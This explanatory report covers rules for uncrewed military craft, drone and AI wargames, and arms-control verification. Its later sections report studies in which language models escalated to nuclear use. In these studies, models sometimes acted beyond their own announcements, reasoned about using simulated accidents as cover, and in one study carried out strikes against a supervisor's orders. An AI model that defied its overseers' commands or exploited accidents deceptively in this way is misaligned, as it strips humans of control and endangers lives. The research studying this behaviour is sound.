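The agreement would set conduct rules for autonomous systems, especially at sea and in the air. States could also tell each other when they were sending such systems into disputed areas, and set up a hotline for incidents. Horowitz and Scharre thought the agreement need not be legally binding, but that states should write it down so each side knew what to expect.

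Ideally, the rules would be self-enforcing, meaning that a side that broke one would hurt itself. The proposal's example is the ban on refusing to take prisoners. Soldiers who expect to be killed if they surrender will fight to the end, so an army that breaks the ban faces harder fighting. The rule that boats meeting head-on turn to starboard is also self-enforcing, but a rule to keep away from a rival's warship is not.

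If the rivals could not agree, a state could announce how its own machines would behave. Horowitz and Scharre suggest a "shoot-second" posture, in which an armed autonomous system never fires first but always fires back. If every state adopted this posture, no such system would fire the first shot.

That conclusion depends on the machines recognising an attack correctly. Suppose that armed machines from two rivals meet 1,000 times a year, and that each machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistaking something harmless for an attack in each encounter. They would exchange fire about once every five years (1,000 × 2 × 0.0001 = 0.2 times a year), even if both states kept their promise. It would also be hard to establish afterwards how each exchange began, because the machine that fired second really had come under fire. The posture also doesn't cover encounters like the one over the Black Sea,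 where the Russian pilots damaged the drone without firing a weapon.

Horowitz and Scharre worried about rules that states would benefit from breaking. Prize law required a submarine to surface before it could lawfully act against a merchant ship, but a surfaced submarine was easy to sink. This led to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. A rule requiring uncrewed boats to broadcast their positions at all times could fail in the same way, because the broadcasts would help an enemy find them during a war.

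They also considered marking each craft with its degree of autonomy, using paint, lights or a radio signal. A fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles under it sends a believable message because others can see the missiles. A light that means "autonomous" is less believable because an owner can fit one to any craft. Many systems also switch between modes, and accidents have happened because operators misunderstood the automation of their own equipment. A foreign captain would find that automation even harder to understand, and trusting a mark he had misread could be more dangerous than having no mark at all.

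### The 2024 package

Shugart's 2024 study for CNAS is narrower and more practical. It covers all uncrewed ships and aircraft, autonomous or not, which avoids the need to tell them apart. It would also amend rules that the United States and China already accept instead of starting again. The study proposes to proceed in stages:

- A unilateral declaration. The United States would announce that it will apply the 2014 memorandum, the 2015 annex and CUES to uncrewed craft. Allies and partners that have signed CUES, such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines, would make matching announcements about the code.
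- Minimal amendments. American and Chinese officers would use their existing maritime talks to extend the same texts explicitly to uncrewed craft. Both governments would promise to follow international safety guidance as far as practicable while the civilian rules catch up.
- Fuller measures. The two sides would agree radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft could contact uncrewed ones. They would not blind an uncrewed craft's navigation sensors or interfere with its control links. A craft that had escaped its owner's control would signal the fact. The two militaries would define types of area where uncrewed craft had to be unarmed, and neither would put nuclear weapons on an uncrewed craft.

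Shugart told Breaking Defense that the declaration would require little of the United States, which would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway. The declaration would therefore hardly change American conduct, which limits what it could achieve. Its value would lie in letting others know what to expect. That is very useful when two boats simply need to avoid each other, even if only one side declares. But if each side gains by pressing the other, a side that declares alone restrains itself and gets nothing in return. Shugart also concedes that China might be more suspicious of rules that Washington had announced first.

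The zones for unarmed craft may be the hardest part to apply. Shugart does not expect either side to accept permanent limits in named places, so the two militaries would agree on types of area beforehand and announce specific zones when tension rose. Patrols would have to tell armed craft from unarmed ones. UNIDIR's *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025) found that almost half of the uncrewed maritime systems it reviewed can carry weapons, including mines, torpedoes and missiles. A gun on deck is easy to see, but the explosive boats used in the Black Sea carry their charge inside the hull. UNIDIR suggests that states could report transfers and purchases of armed uncrewed craft to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. These reports would show which navies own such craft, but not what a particular boat is carrying.

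Every stage also allows the rules to be suspended. The United States could suspend its declaration at any time, and under the fuller agreement either side could exempt its uncrewed systems for as long as it wished. If most of the danger arises in crises, this clause would remove the protection when it was most needed. However, neither military is likely to sign without it, and an open suspension is better than a secret breach because it warns the other side not to rely on the rules. A suspension during a crisis could still look like preparation for an attack. A notice period of a few days would reduce that risk, but the proposal does not include one.

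The ban on nuclear weapons is the only promise that neither side could suspend. Yet according to CNAS, a rival probably cannot verify whether an uncrewed craft carries nuclear weapons. One expert whom Shugart interviewed raised another difficulty: the US military has a long-standing policy of not discussing whether a particular ship or aircraft carries them.

### What a rival can observe

Because trust between the United States and China is low, the 2024 study recommends rules about things that each side can check for itself. It sorts the possibilities roughly as follows:

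- Usually observable: position, course and speed; markings and lights; visible weapons; how a craft behaves in everyday encounters; and what it broadcasts by voice or through identification systems such as AIS, which radar and other sensors can check.
- Usually not observable: whether software or a remote operator is in control; the rules for using force that the owner has programmed; who owns or operates the craft; how many are in the area; and how the owner will react to losing one.

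The list explains several choices in the package. A patrol can film a boat cutting across a ship's bow, but the footage would not show whether the boat's code could have made it open fire. Horowitz and Scharre had already argued that this difference makes conduct rules more workable than a ban on autonomy. Conduct rules also avoid some of China's objections to inspection. According to CNAS, Chinese experts tend to think that verification favours the stronger side and should come after trust.

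Observation has a weakness, though, because a navy can change the software on all its boats overnight, whereas it would have to retrain human captains. A rival that has watched those boats give way for a year knows only how they behaved with the software they had then. Observation therefore works best for small breaches in repeated encounters, where the victim can notice the change and respond. It offers little protection against a program reserved for the first hour of a war, which only some form of inspection or secure record-keeping could reveal. Easily changed software can also improve safety, since a navy that finds a dangerous fault after a complaint can correct it across the whole fleet at once.

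A rival can also learn about a machine's hidden programming by provoking it and recording how the machine, or its remote operator, reacts. CNAS calls the result "stimulative intelligence." Jamming is an obvious method. Founders Pledge observes that once communications fail, a craft with some autonomy will keep working and one without it may not, so jamming reveals a difference that is otherwise invisible.

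Published rules would only partly reduce this incentive. A navy could learn from the rules that a boat gives way to traffic from starboard, but it would still have a reason to harass the boat to find out what it does when cornered. Rules could even help the harasser, because a rival could steer a boat that always gives way out of an area by repeatedly approaching from its starboard side. A ban on such manoeuvres would not prevent them, but the pattern would be easy to record and complain about.

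### Two boats on crossing courses

An invented example shows what the proposed rules would change. An uncrewed American boat is heading north at 20 knots, and an uncrewed Chinese boat is heading west at the same speed. Each is one nautical mile from the point where their courses cross, so both will reach it in three minutes. Then jamming cuts the American boat's control link, and neither operator knows where the jamming is coming from.

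Under the present rules, the encounter could go like this:

1. The two navies cannot be sure which rules apply. The 2014 memorandum and CUES appear to exclude both boats, and the COLREGs apply only if the boats are vessels. Suppose that both navies follow the COLREGs anyway.
2. The American boat has the Chinese one on its starboard side, so it must keep out of the way. The Chinese boat should hold its course and speed.
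3. The American operator can no longer steer. Depending on its software, the boat may give way by itself, stop, turn for home or carry straight on. The Chinese operator does not know which.
4. The Chinese operator calls by radio and gets no answer. The COLREGs do provide a signal for a vessel that cannot manoeuvre as required: two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day. Other powered vessels must then keep out of its way. But it is unclear whether a lost link qualifies, and a small boat may not carry the lights.
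5. With a minute left, the boats are about 870 metres apart. The COLREGs allow the Chinese boat to act once the other is clearly not giving way, but its operator has spent two of the three minutes finding that out. If he hesitates any longer, the boats may collide.
6. After a collision, the American operator, whose screen went blank just before it, suspects that China jammed the boat and then rammed it. Chinese officers suspect that the Americans aimed it at theirs. If Chinese sailors pick up the wreck, the two governments will repeat the argument over the glider.

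Under the proposed rules, the same encounter could go differently:

1. Both boats count as vessels, so both operators know that the American boat should give way.
2. Neither side may interfere with the other's control links. This would not stop a third party or a determined rival, so the American boat loses its link as before.
3. The boat automatically signals a loss of control, with lights and on an agreed radio frequency. Within 30 seconds the Chinese operator knows not to expect it to turn.
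4. The Chinese boat slows to 10 knots and lets the American boat cross ahead. Ignoring the time it takes to slow down, they come no closer than about 690 metres.
5. The Chinese navy reports the signal to the American side. It leaves the drifting boat alone, because the salvage clause now covers it.

This version assumes that the new signal would have the same effect as the two red lights, making the Chinese boat responsible for keeping clear. The signal provides most of the benefit, because it gives the Chinese operator two and a half minutes to act instead of one. It could be simple. The Federation of American Scientists' *incidents at sea* (2009) quotes entries from the table of signals that the American and Russian navies use, such as "UY2" for a ship preparing a missile exercise and "ZL3" for a signal received but not understood. The United States and China could add a similar code for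 a lost control link.

A navy could send the signal falsely to make a rival give way, although a boat that recovered every time the other had moved would soon arouse suspicion. Militaries may object more strongly to sending it honestly, because whoever is jamming the boat would learn that the jamming works. That information would be valuable in a war, so navies would probably want to switch the signal off in a crisis. Revealing it does less harm in peacetime, when most encounters happen.

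### The tabletop exercise

CNAS tried out draft measures at a workshop in Washington in 2023. Participants included current and former American policymakers, military officers, diplomats, academics and specialists from AI companies, according to Founders Pledge, which had given the project $100,000 and advised another fund to give the same amount. They discussed a draft of Shugart's paper, then took part in an exercise run by Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

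The exercise was set in 2030. China was holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands, and the United States had sent a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed ships and aircraft in the area, and war seemed close. The organisers divided the participants into groups and gave each group different assumptions about which confidence-building measures the two countries had adopted before the crisis. Each group then considered how events might unfold.

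The main conclusion, Breaking Defense reported, was that the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused them, or accepted them and then cheated. Predictable American machines would at least remove one source of confusion. Shugart also concluded that the measures might not work in a full crisis, because both governments might want to use uncrewed craft for confrontations too dangerous with people aboard. He called this a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, an idea examined more directly in other wargames.

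The two findings are compatible because rules could prevent an accident in normal times from starting a crisis, even if both sides dropped them once a crisis had begun. But the exercise is weak evidence for either finding. The participants imagined a single scenario, and differences between the groups could have come from their members as much as from the measures. The list of participants also includes no Chinese officials, whose willingness to keep to the rules is the main uncertainty.

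None of the US–China texts is known to have changed since the study appeared. The maritime talks that Shugart wanted to use for the minimal amendments have resumed, so the two militaries at least have a place to discuss them.

### The code for autonomous ships

Civilian regulators have moved further. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for remotely operated and autonomous ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. It covers areas such as navigation, remote control centres and cybersecurity, and it leaves each ship's master responsible even if the master is not on board.

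The code would not have helped in any of the incidents described so far. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026), so it leaves out small craft such as the Lightfish. According to Friedman's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), an analysis of an advanced draft, the code does not apply to warships either. Friedman also found a tension in the draft, which defines autonomous ships as able to operate without human intervention but requires human oversight of them.

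The IMO plans to adopt a binding version of the code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. In early 2024, CNAS reported a target of 2028. Several delegations called the 2032 date unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111th Session*. The committee also ran out of time to design the trial phase in which states will report their experience with the voluntary code, and postponed that work to its December 2026 session.

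Military negotiators could still borrow from the code, as they borrowed from the COLREGs for INCSEA and the 2014 memorandum. One provision lets a government treat a remote control centre as directly associated with a ship's bridge. If the United States and China accepted the same idea for naval craft, an officer and operators ashore could count as a boat's commander and crew, so remotely operated boats would fit the existing definition of a military vessel. Rivals have also worked together on the civilian text. China drafted the certificates that the committee used as its starting point, Russia reported on autonomous ships sailing under its flag, and the U.S. Coast Guard describes the United States as a leader in the discussions. They had less to lose there, since a safe cargo ship gives none of them a military advantage.

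## Wargames and simulated crises with drones and AI agents

Crises between armed rivals are rare, so researchers study escalation with wargames, in which players decide how to respond to an invented crisis. In one experiment, military players retaliated less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed plane, and a real crisis in 2019 broadly supports that result. The evidence is less reassuring when software makes the decisions. In a 2026 study of simulated nuclear crises, language models threatened to use or used nuclear weapons in almost every game, although the rules encouraged them to.

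### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) uses these cases to introduce "remote-controlled restraint", the idea that leaders who have lost only a machine are less angry and see less need to weaken the attacker's forces, so they should respond more mildly.

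The two Russian losses may have differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran an experiment that varied only the aircraft. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) dates the experiment to 2017. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as an American planning cell. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia had a territorial dispute with an American ally, and a Katunian missile had brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane in the ally's airspace. Four teams read that the plane was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

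None of the four drone teams recommended a strike on Katunia, and the consensus on one of them was "We are not going to war over a Predator." The other three teams all recommended a strike. An army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Two of the three teams also sent troops across the border to recover the bodies.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only seven teams. If three of them would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, the probability that those three were the ones that lost the crewed plane is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

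Every crewed loss in the wargame involved four deaths, so the game could not separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of an attack on a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. In versions where the pilot was rescued or captured, the officers still chose harsher responses, on average, than they did for the loss of a drone.

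The drone teams responded to the attack. One planned to escort later drones with fighter jets and threatened to use force next time. That plan would put pilots within range of the missiles that had just shot down the drone, so the next aircraft shot down might have a crew.

Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a rival keeps shooting drones down. In another wargame, he found that players were more willing to attack drones when they expected little retaliation. If losing a drone were a tenth as likely to start a wider fight as losing a crewed plane, drones would still increase the overall risk once rivals attacked them more than ten times as often. In his later book, quoted in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". This resembles Shugart's "half-rung" for uncrewed craft.

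### Iran's shootdown of an American drone

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Tension was already high because President Trump had withdrawn the United States from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Trump wrote the next day that he had called off a strike on Iranian targets ten minutes before it was due. A general had told him that about 150 people would die, which he thought was disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

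The World (2022) credits the lack of a crew with keeping the shootdown from starting a broader war. Trump's remarks that day support this explanation. He said, "We had nobody in the drone," and added that a crew would have made "a big, big difference".

The case fits Lin-Greenberg's theory, since losing a drone rather than a crew made restraint easier, but it was a much closer call than his games. None of his drone teams wanted a strike, whereas the US government prepared one and, by Trump's account, came within minutes of launching it. The aircraft's price may partly explain the difference. A player described the Predator, which costs about $4 million, as "a mostly disposable asset", and the RQ-4 cost about 30 times as much. Trump also said he stopped the strike because of the expected Iranian deaths, so a plan likely to kill fewer people might have gone ahead.

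### A game with autonomous forces on both sides

In Lin-Greenberg's scenario people made all the decisions. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied what might happen if machines made some of them, in a game described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It was set in a future in which China was the strongest power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all of them had autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, published an account of the moves:

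1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from an AI system that advised its commanders. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. The United States and Japan exercised around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched.
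3. On the instructions of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. They then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths.
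6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory, and the American players said they would have considered attacking its carriers next.

The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

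RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of moves points at least as strongly to two mistakes that could have happened at a slower pace. The American players could not interpret a blockade that a machine had devised, and the Chinese side treated uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk targets until its rivals hit back.

The game also shows that attacking drones can start a fight that kills people, even if the drones' owner wants a proportionate response. China had destroyed only drones, but the submarine its rivals could hit in return had a crew.

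According to the Sasakawa account, RAND associated the lowest risk with people making decisions and machines doing the fighting, roughly as the United States and Japan operated, and the highest risk with machines making decisions while people were exposed to attack, as on the Chinese side. The cautious side was at a disadvantage because China kept the initiative. This was a single game, so the players' personalities could explain the results as much as the mix of people and machines. RAND also reported that players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, although a rival at sea usually could not see the change.

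*Algorithmic Stability*, a later study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had a comparison group but tested a narrower question. CSIS recruited 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience and, in early 2023, had them advise one nuclear power in a crisis with another. Some players received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and others did not. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly.

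The uninformed group did want more diplomatic contact, partly to find out how the rival was using AI. Players in the other group worried that an automated warning system might mistake extra surveillance flights for deliberate escalation. CSIS took the result as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but 29 players are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The organisers had also scripted the rival's moves in advance, so the experiment tested how people react to uncertainty about a rival's AI and could not test how that AI would behave.

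### Early experiments with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and diplomatic decisions for invented nations. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated at first, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues add that the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

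*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. The scenario is unusually close to the accidents that safety rules are meant to contain. American forces near Taiwan had a new AI weapon, which misfired in fully automatic mode and killed Chinese personnel. Players then recommended a response. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

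These models are long obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. In two 2026 studies, newer models still escalated, and how much they escalated depended heavily on how the researchers prompted them.

### Nuclear crises between models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a feared first strike.

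On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions. Whichever side chose the higher-valued action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

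Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. The table shows how many times each model reached or exceeded each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat to destroy cities | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2, both through simulated accidents |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 95% of the games. That figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because a threat to destroy cities ranks above a tactical strike and so counts as reaching that level. But escalation was certainly common, and threats seldom stopped it. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options for de-escalation or surrender. The mildest move they chose, returning all forces to where they started, made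 up about 7% of choices.

The rules help to explain this. A model lost territory when it chose a milder action than its opponent, so conceding usually brought it closer to defeat. Threatening to destroy cities also gained much less territory if neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon, which gave the models a reason to use one. Some briefings also encouraged escalation. Gemini deliberately started an all-out war in the first-strike scenario, where the instructions said that success required "decisive nuclear action". The games therefore show that these models would escalate when escalation was rewarded, but not that they prefer to escalate.

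The models nevertheless behaved differently under the same rules. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained. It reached the tactical level on only one of the six sides it played and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level on all eight sides it played and won six games. Such a change is expected in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because restraint brings no benefit in the last round. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with, some of which also threatened the state's survival. But GPT-5.2 also escalated in the race for minerals, so a threat to survival cannot be the whole explanation. Claude's typical peak escalation was equally high with and without a deadline.

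Payne also argues that opponents who believe each other's threats may escalate faster. His main example is the game Claude played against itself, which became nuclear on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. But GPT-5.2 found its own copy just as believable, and that game lasted all 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. Each model played only one game against itself, and the scenarios differed, so these results can't settle whether Payne is right.

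The study's simulated accidents are its most useful part for judging accidental escalation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that this was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began when an accident replaced the action it had chosen, which was a final warning in one game and a series of limited nuclear strikes in the other.

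A model could admit an accident in its public statement, much as India did over its stray drone in 2017. But all three models sometimes reasoned about exploiting the accident instead. Claude's reasoning, for example, included the option of using one as cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. A communication channel for explaining accidents is less useful if each side suspects the other of looking for ways to exploit them.

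### Eight models and 380,000 answers

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked models for single recommendations instead of running a contest, so no model could win by escalating. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation. The researchers cast real countries as the decision-maker and varied some of the wording. They asked eight American and Chinese models each resulting question five times, shuffling the order of the answer choices, and collected 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the choices were no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force.

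The two nuclear options together made up between 8% and 23% of a model's answers. The lowest and highest shares came from two Chinese models, ERNIE 4.5 and GLM-4.7 respectively. Most of these nuclear answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%.

These rates look far lower than Payne's partly because his models had many chances to escalate in each game. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions between the two sides. If each decision independently had a 1.9% chance of leading to nuclear use, about 46% of games would include it (1 − 0.981^32), less than half of the 95% Payne counted. His scoring, his scenarios, and the way one side's moves provoked the other probably account for much of the remaining gap.

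The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. An officer who asked once could get advice that the same model would contradict if asked again. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That may reflect a real difference in strategy, but the experiment could not determine whether it did. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike.

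### What happened when researchers added constraints

The most useful comparison would be to play the same crisis many times with and without an agreement. The CNAS exercise on uncrewed craft varied the agreements its groups assumed, but it was too small to measure their effect. The experiments with models tested other kinds of constraint, mostly less directly.

The models in Payne's games could communicate through an announcement on each turn, which gave them a way to reassure each other. On average, their actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of low-level moves, but went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of higher-level moves. This is what one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma. Every game included the announcements, so the study cannot show whether the models would have escalated more without them.

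Another constraint is an order from a human supervisor. Xu and colleagues tested 12 models in 2025, including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that models in these simulations carried out nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and that better reasoning did not reduce the risk. An order therefore does not give the supervisor a veto, because a language model receives it as text and may fail to follow it. A launcher that will not fire without a person's code does not depend on the model following orders.

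Developers can also train models to be cautious. Payne suspects that this explains GPT-5.2's restraint when it had no deadline, though he could not check without details of OpenAI's training. If he is right, the training raised the model's threshold for escalation but did not rule escalation out. It may also explain why GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war.

Anyone testing such a constraint would have to rule out effects of wording. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English. If changing the language can have that effect, a drop in strikes after an instruction to show restraint might also come from the change in wording rather than from what the instruction asks. Researchers would need to test several versions of the instruction, along with prompt changes of similar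 length that don't ask for restraint.

### From a simulated crisis to a real one

Human wargames rarely meet ordinary scientific standards. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes small numbers of games and uncontrolled variables as "the norm". Players may also take more risks than they would in a real crisis, because nobody dies in a game. This makes the strikes by three of Lin-Greenberg's teams somewhat less convincing as evidence, but it makes the restraint of his drone teams more convincing, because they held back even though a strike would have had no real consequences for them.

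Models have nothing at stake in any crisis, real or simulated. Payne suggests that the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons may rest partly on fear, which the models may lack. The models may also have been acting out an assigned role. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, and some of the "madman" reasoning he quotes closely follows that description. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This reduces the problem, but a model could still treat the whole crisis as a game to win. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a study of models in repeated games, does not claim that they mirror human leaders or states.

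Recommending an action is also very different from controlling a weapon. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A language model is more likely to draft options for an officer after a collision than to steer the boat that causes it, and its advice could affect how likely the incident is to escalate. The boat's software has different faults, such as misreading a sensor or reacting badly to a lost link, and a written question about nuclear strategy does not test for them. Financial markets offer better evidence about programs that react to each other with nobody in between.

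Even if the experiments are treated as tests of advice, they don't include a person receiving it. Lamparth and colleagues put the experts and the models in separate simulations, and the two 2026 studies had no human players. An experienced officer might reject an aggressive recommendation, or accept it because time was short and the reasoning sounded confident. To find out, researchers would have to give a model's advice to some human players but not others and compare their decisions.

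## Inspection treaties and the problem of verifying software

Researchers who run simulated crises can read every move a model makes and much of its reasoning. A navy that meets a rival's machines at sea has no such access, so it must decide how far to believe what the rival says about them. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear missiles, and for about three decades they dealt with it by letting each other's inspectors count the missiles. Inspectors cannot count autonomy, so most ideas for verifying it rely on records of what a machine did or on evidence that its software has not changed.

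### Counting missiles and warheads

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet. Inspectors first visited every declared site, 31 in the United States and 133 in the Soviet Union, to check the lists the governments had exchanged. They then watched crews destroy the missiles and came back at short notice to look for any that remained. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's former missile plants around the clock. By the time inspections ended in May 2001, the Americans had carried out 851 and the Soviets and their successors 540.

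The short-notice visits left little time to hide anything. In an account quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors flew in without saying where they wanted to go and named the site within 24 hours, after which their hosts had nine hours to get them there. Some checks required instruments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts that the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

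The INF Treaty's missile ban outlasted its inspections by 18 years. In CSBA's *Arms Control* (2021), the former Pentagon official Eric Edelman writes that Russia apparently decided around 2008 to develop missiles that would violate the ban, such as the 9M729 cruise missile. The United States tried for about five years to bring Russia back into compliance, while Russia made accusations of its own. The United States withdrew in August 2019. Even if inspections had continued, inspectors might have missed the new missile, because their short-notice visits had covered only declared sites.

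New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The 1991 START I treaty had allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that one New START inspection could cover what had taken two under START I.

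New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten of which could include a warhead count. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), officers at a missile or submarine base declared how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads as long as the inspectors could still count them. Each side could therefore prove how many warheads a missile carried without revealing how they worked, and a military would want the same protection in any check on its software.

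By about 2020, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications under New START, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. Russia refused to allow inspections in 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023, though it promised to keep to the limits. The State Department was highly confident that Russia did not go far above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit slightly at times. Satellites and other sensors could not replace the inspectors, because they could not show how many warheads each missile carried.

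In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no dialogue was under way.

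Each side now has more reason to prepare for the other's build-up. In July, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva said the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, according to *Гатилов: СНВ-3 не был продлен в феврале из-за позиции Вашингтона* (Mamrov, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin said talks should have started "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). In November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026). But inspectors cannot verify compliance with a general principle, and *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed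 Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) notes that no legally binding limit on American or Russian nuclear forces remains.

### Watching armies

The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's entire territory. It took effect in 2002, and members had made 1,500 flights by October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). Almost a third of all flights went over Russia and Belarus, which together had to accept up to 42 a year, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

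The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. It complained that Russia had restricted flights over Moscow and Kaliningrad and along part of the border with Georgia, according to a 2021 Congressional Research Service update. Russia then demanded a binding promise that the remaining members would not pass data on Russia to Washington. Sixteen European members rejected the demand, and Russia left in December 2021. The other 32 members pledged to continue, but NATO countries do not conduct observation flights over each other, so the treaty had lost much of its purpose.

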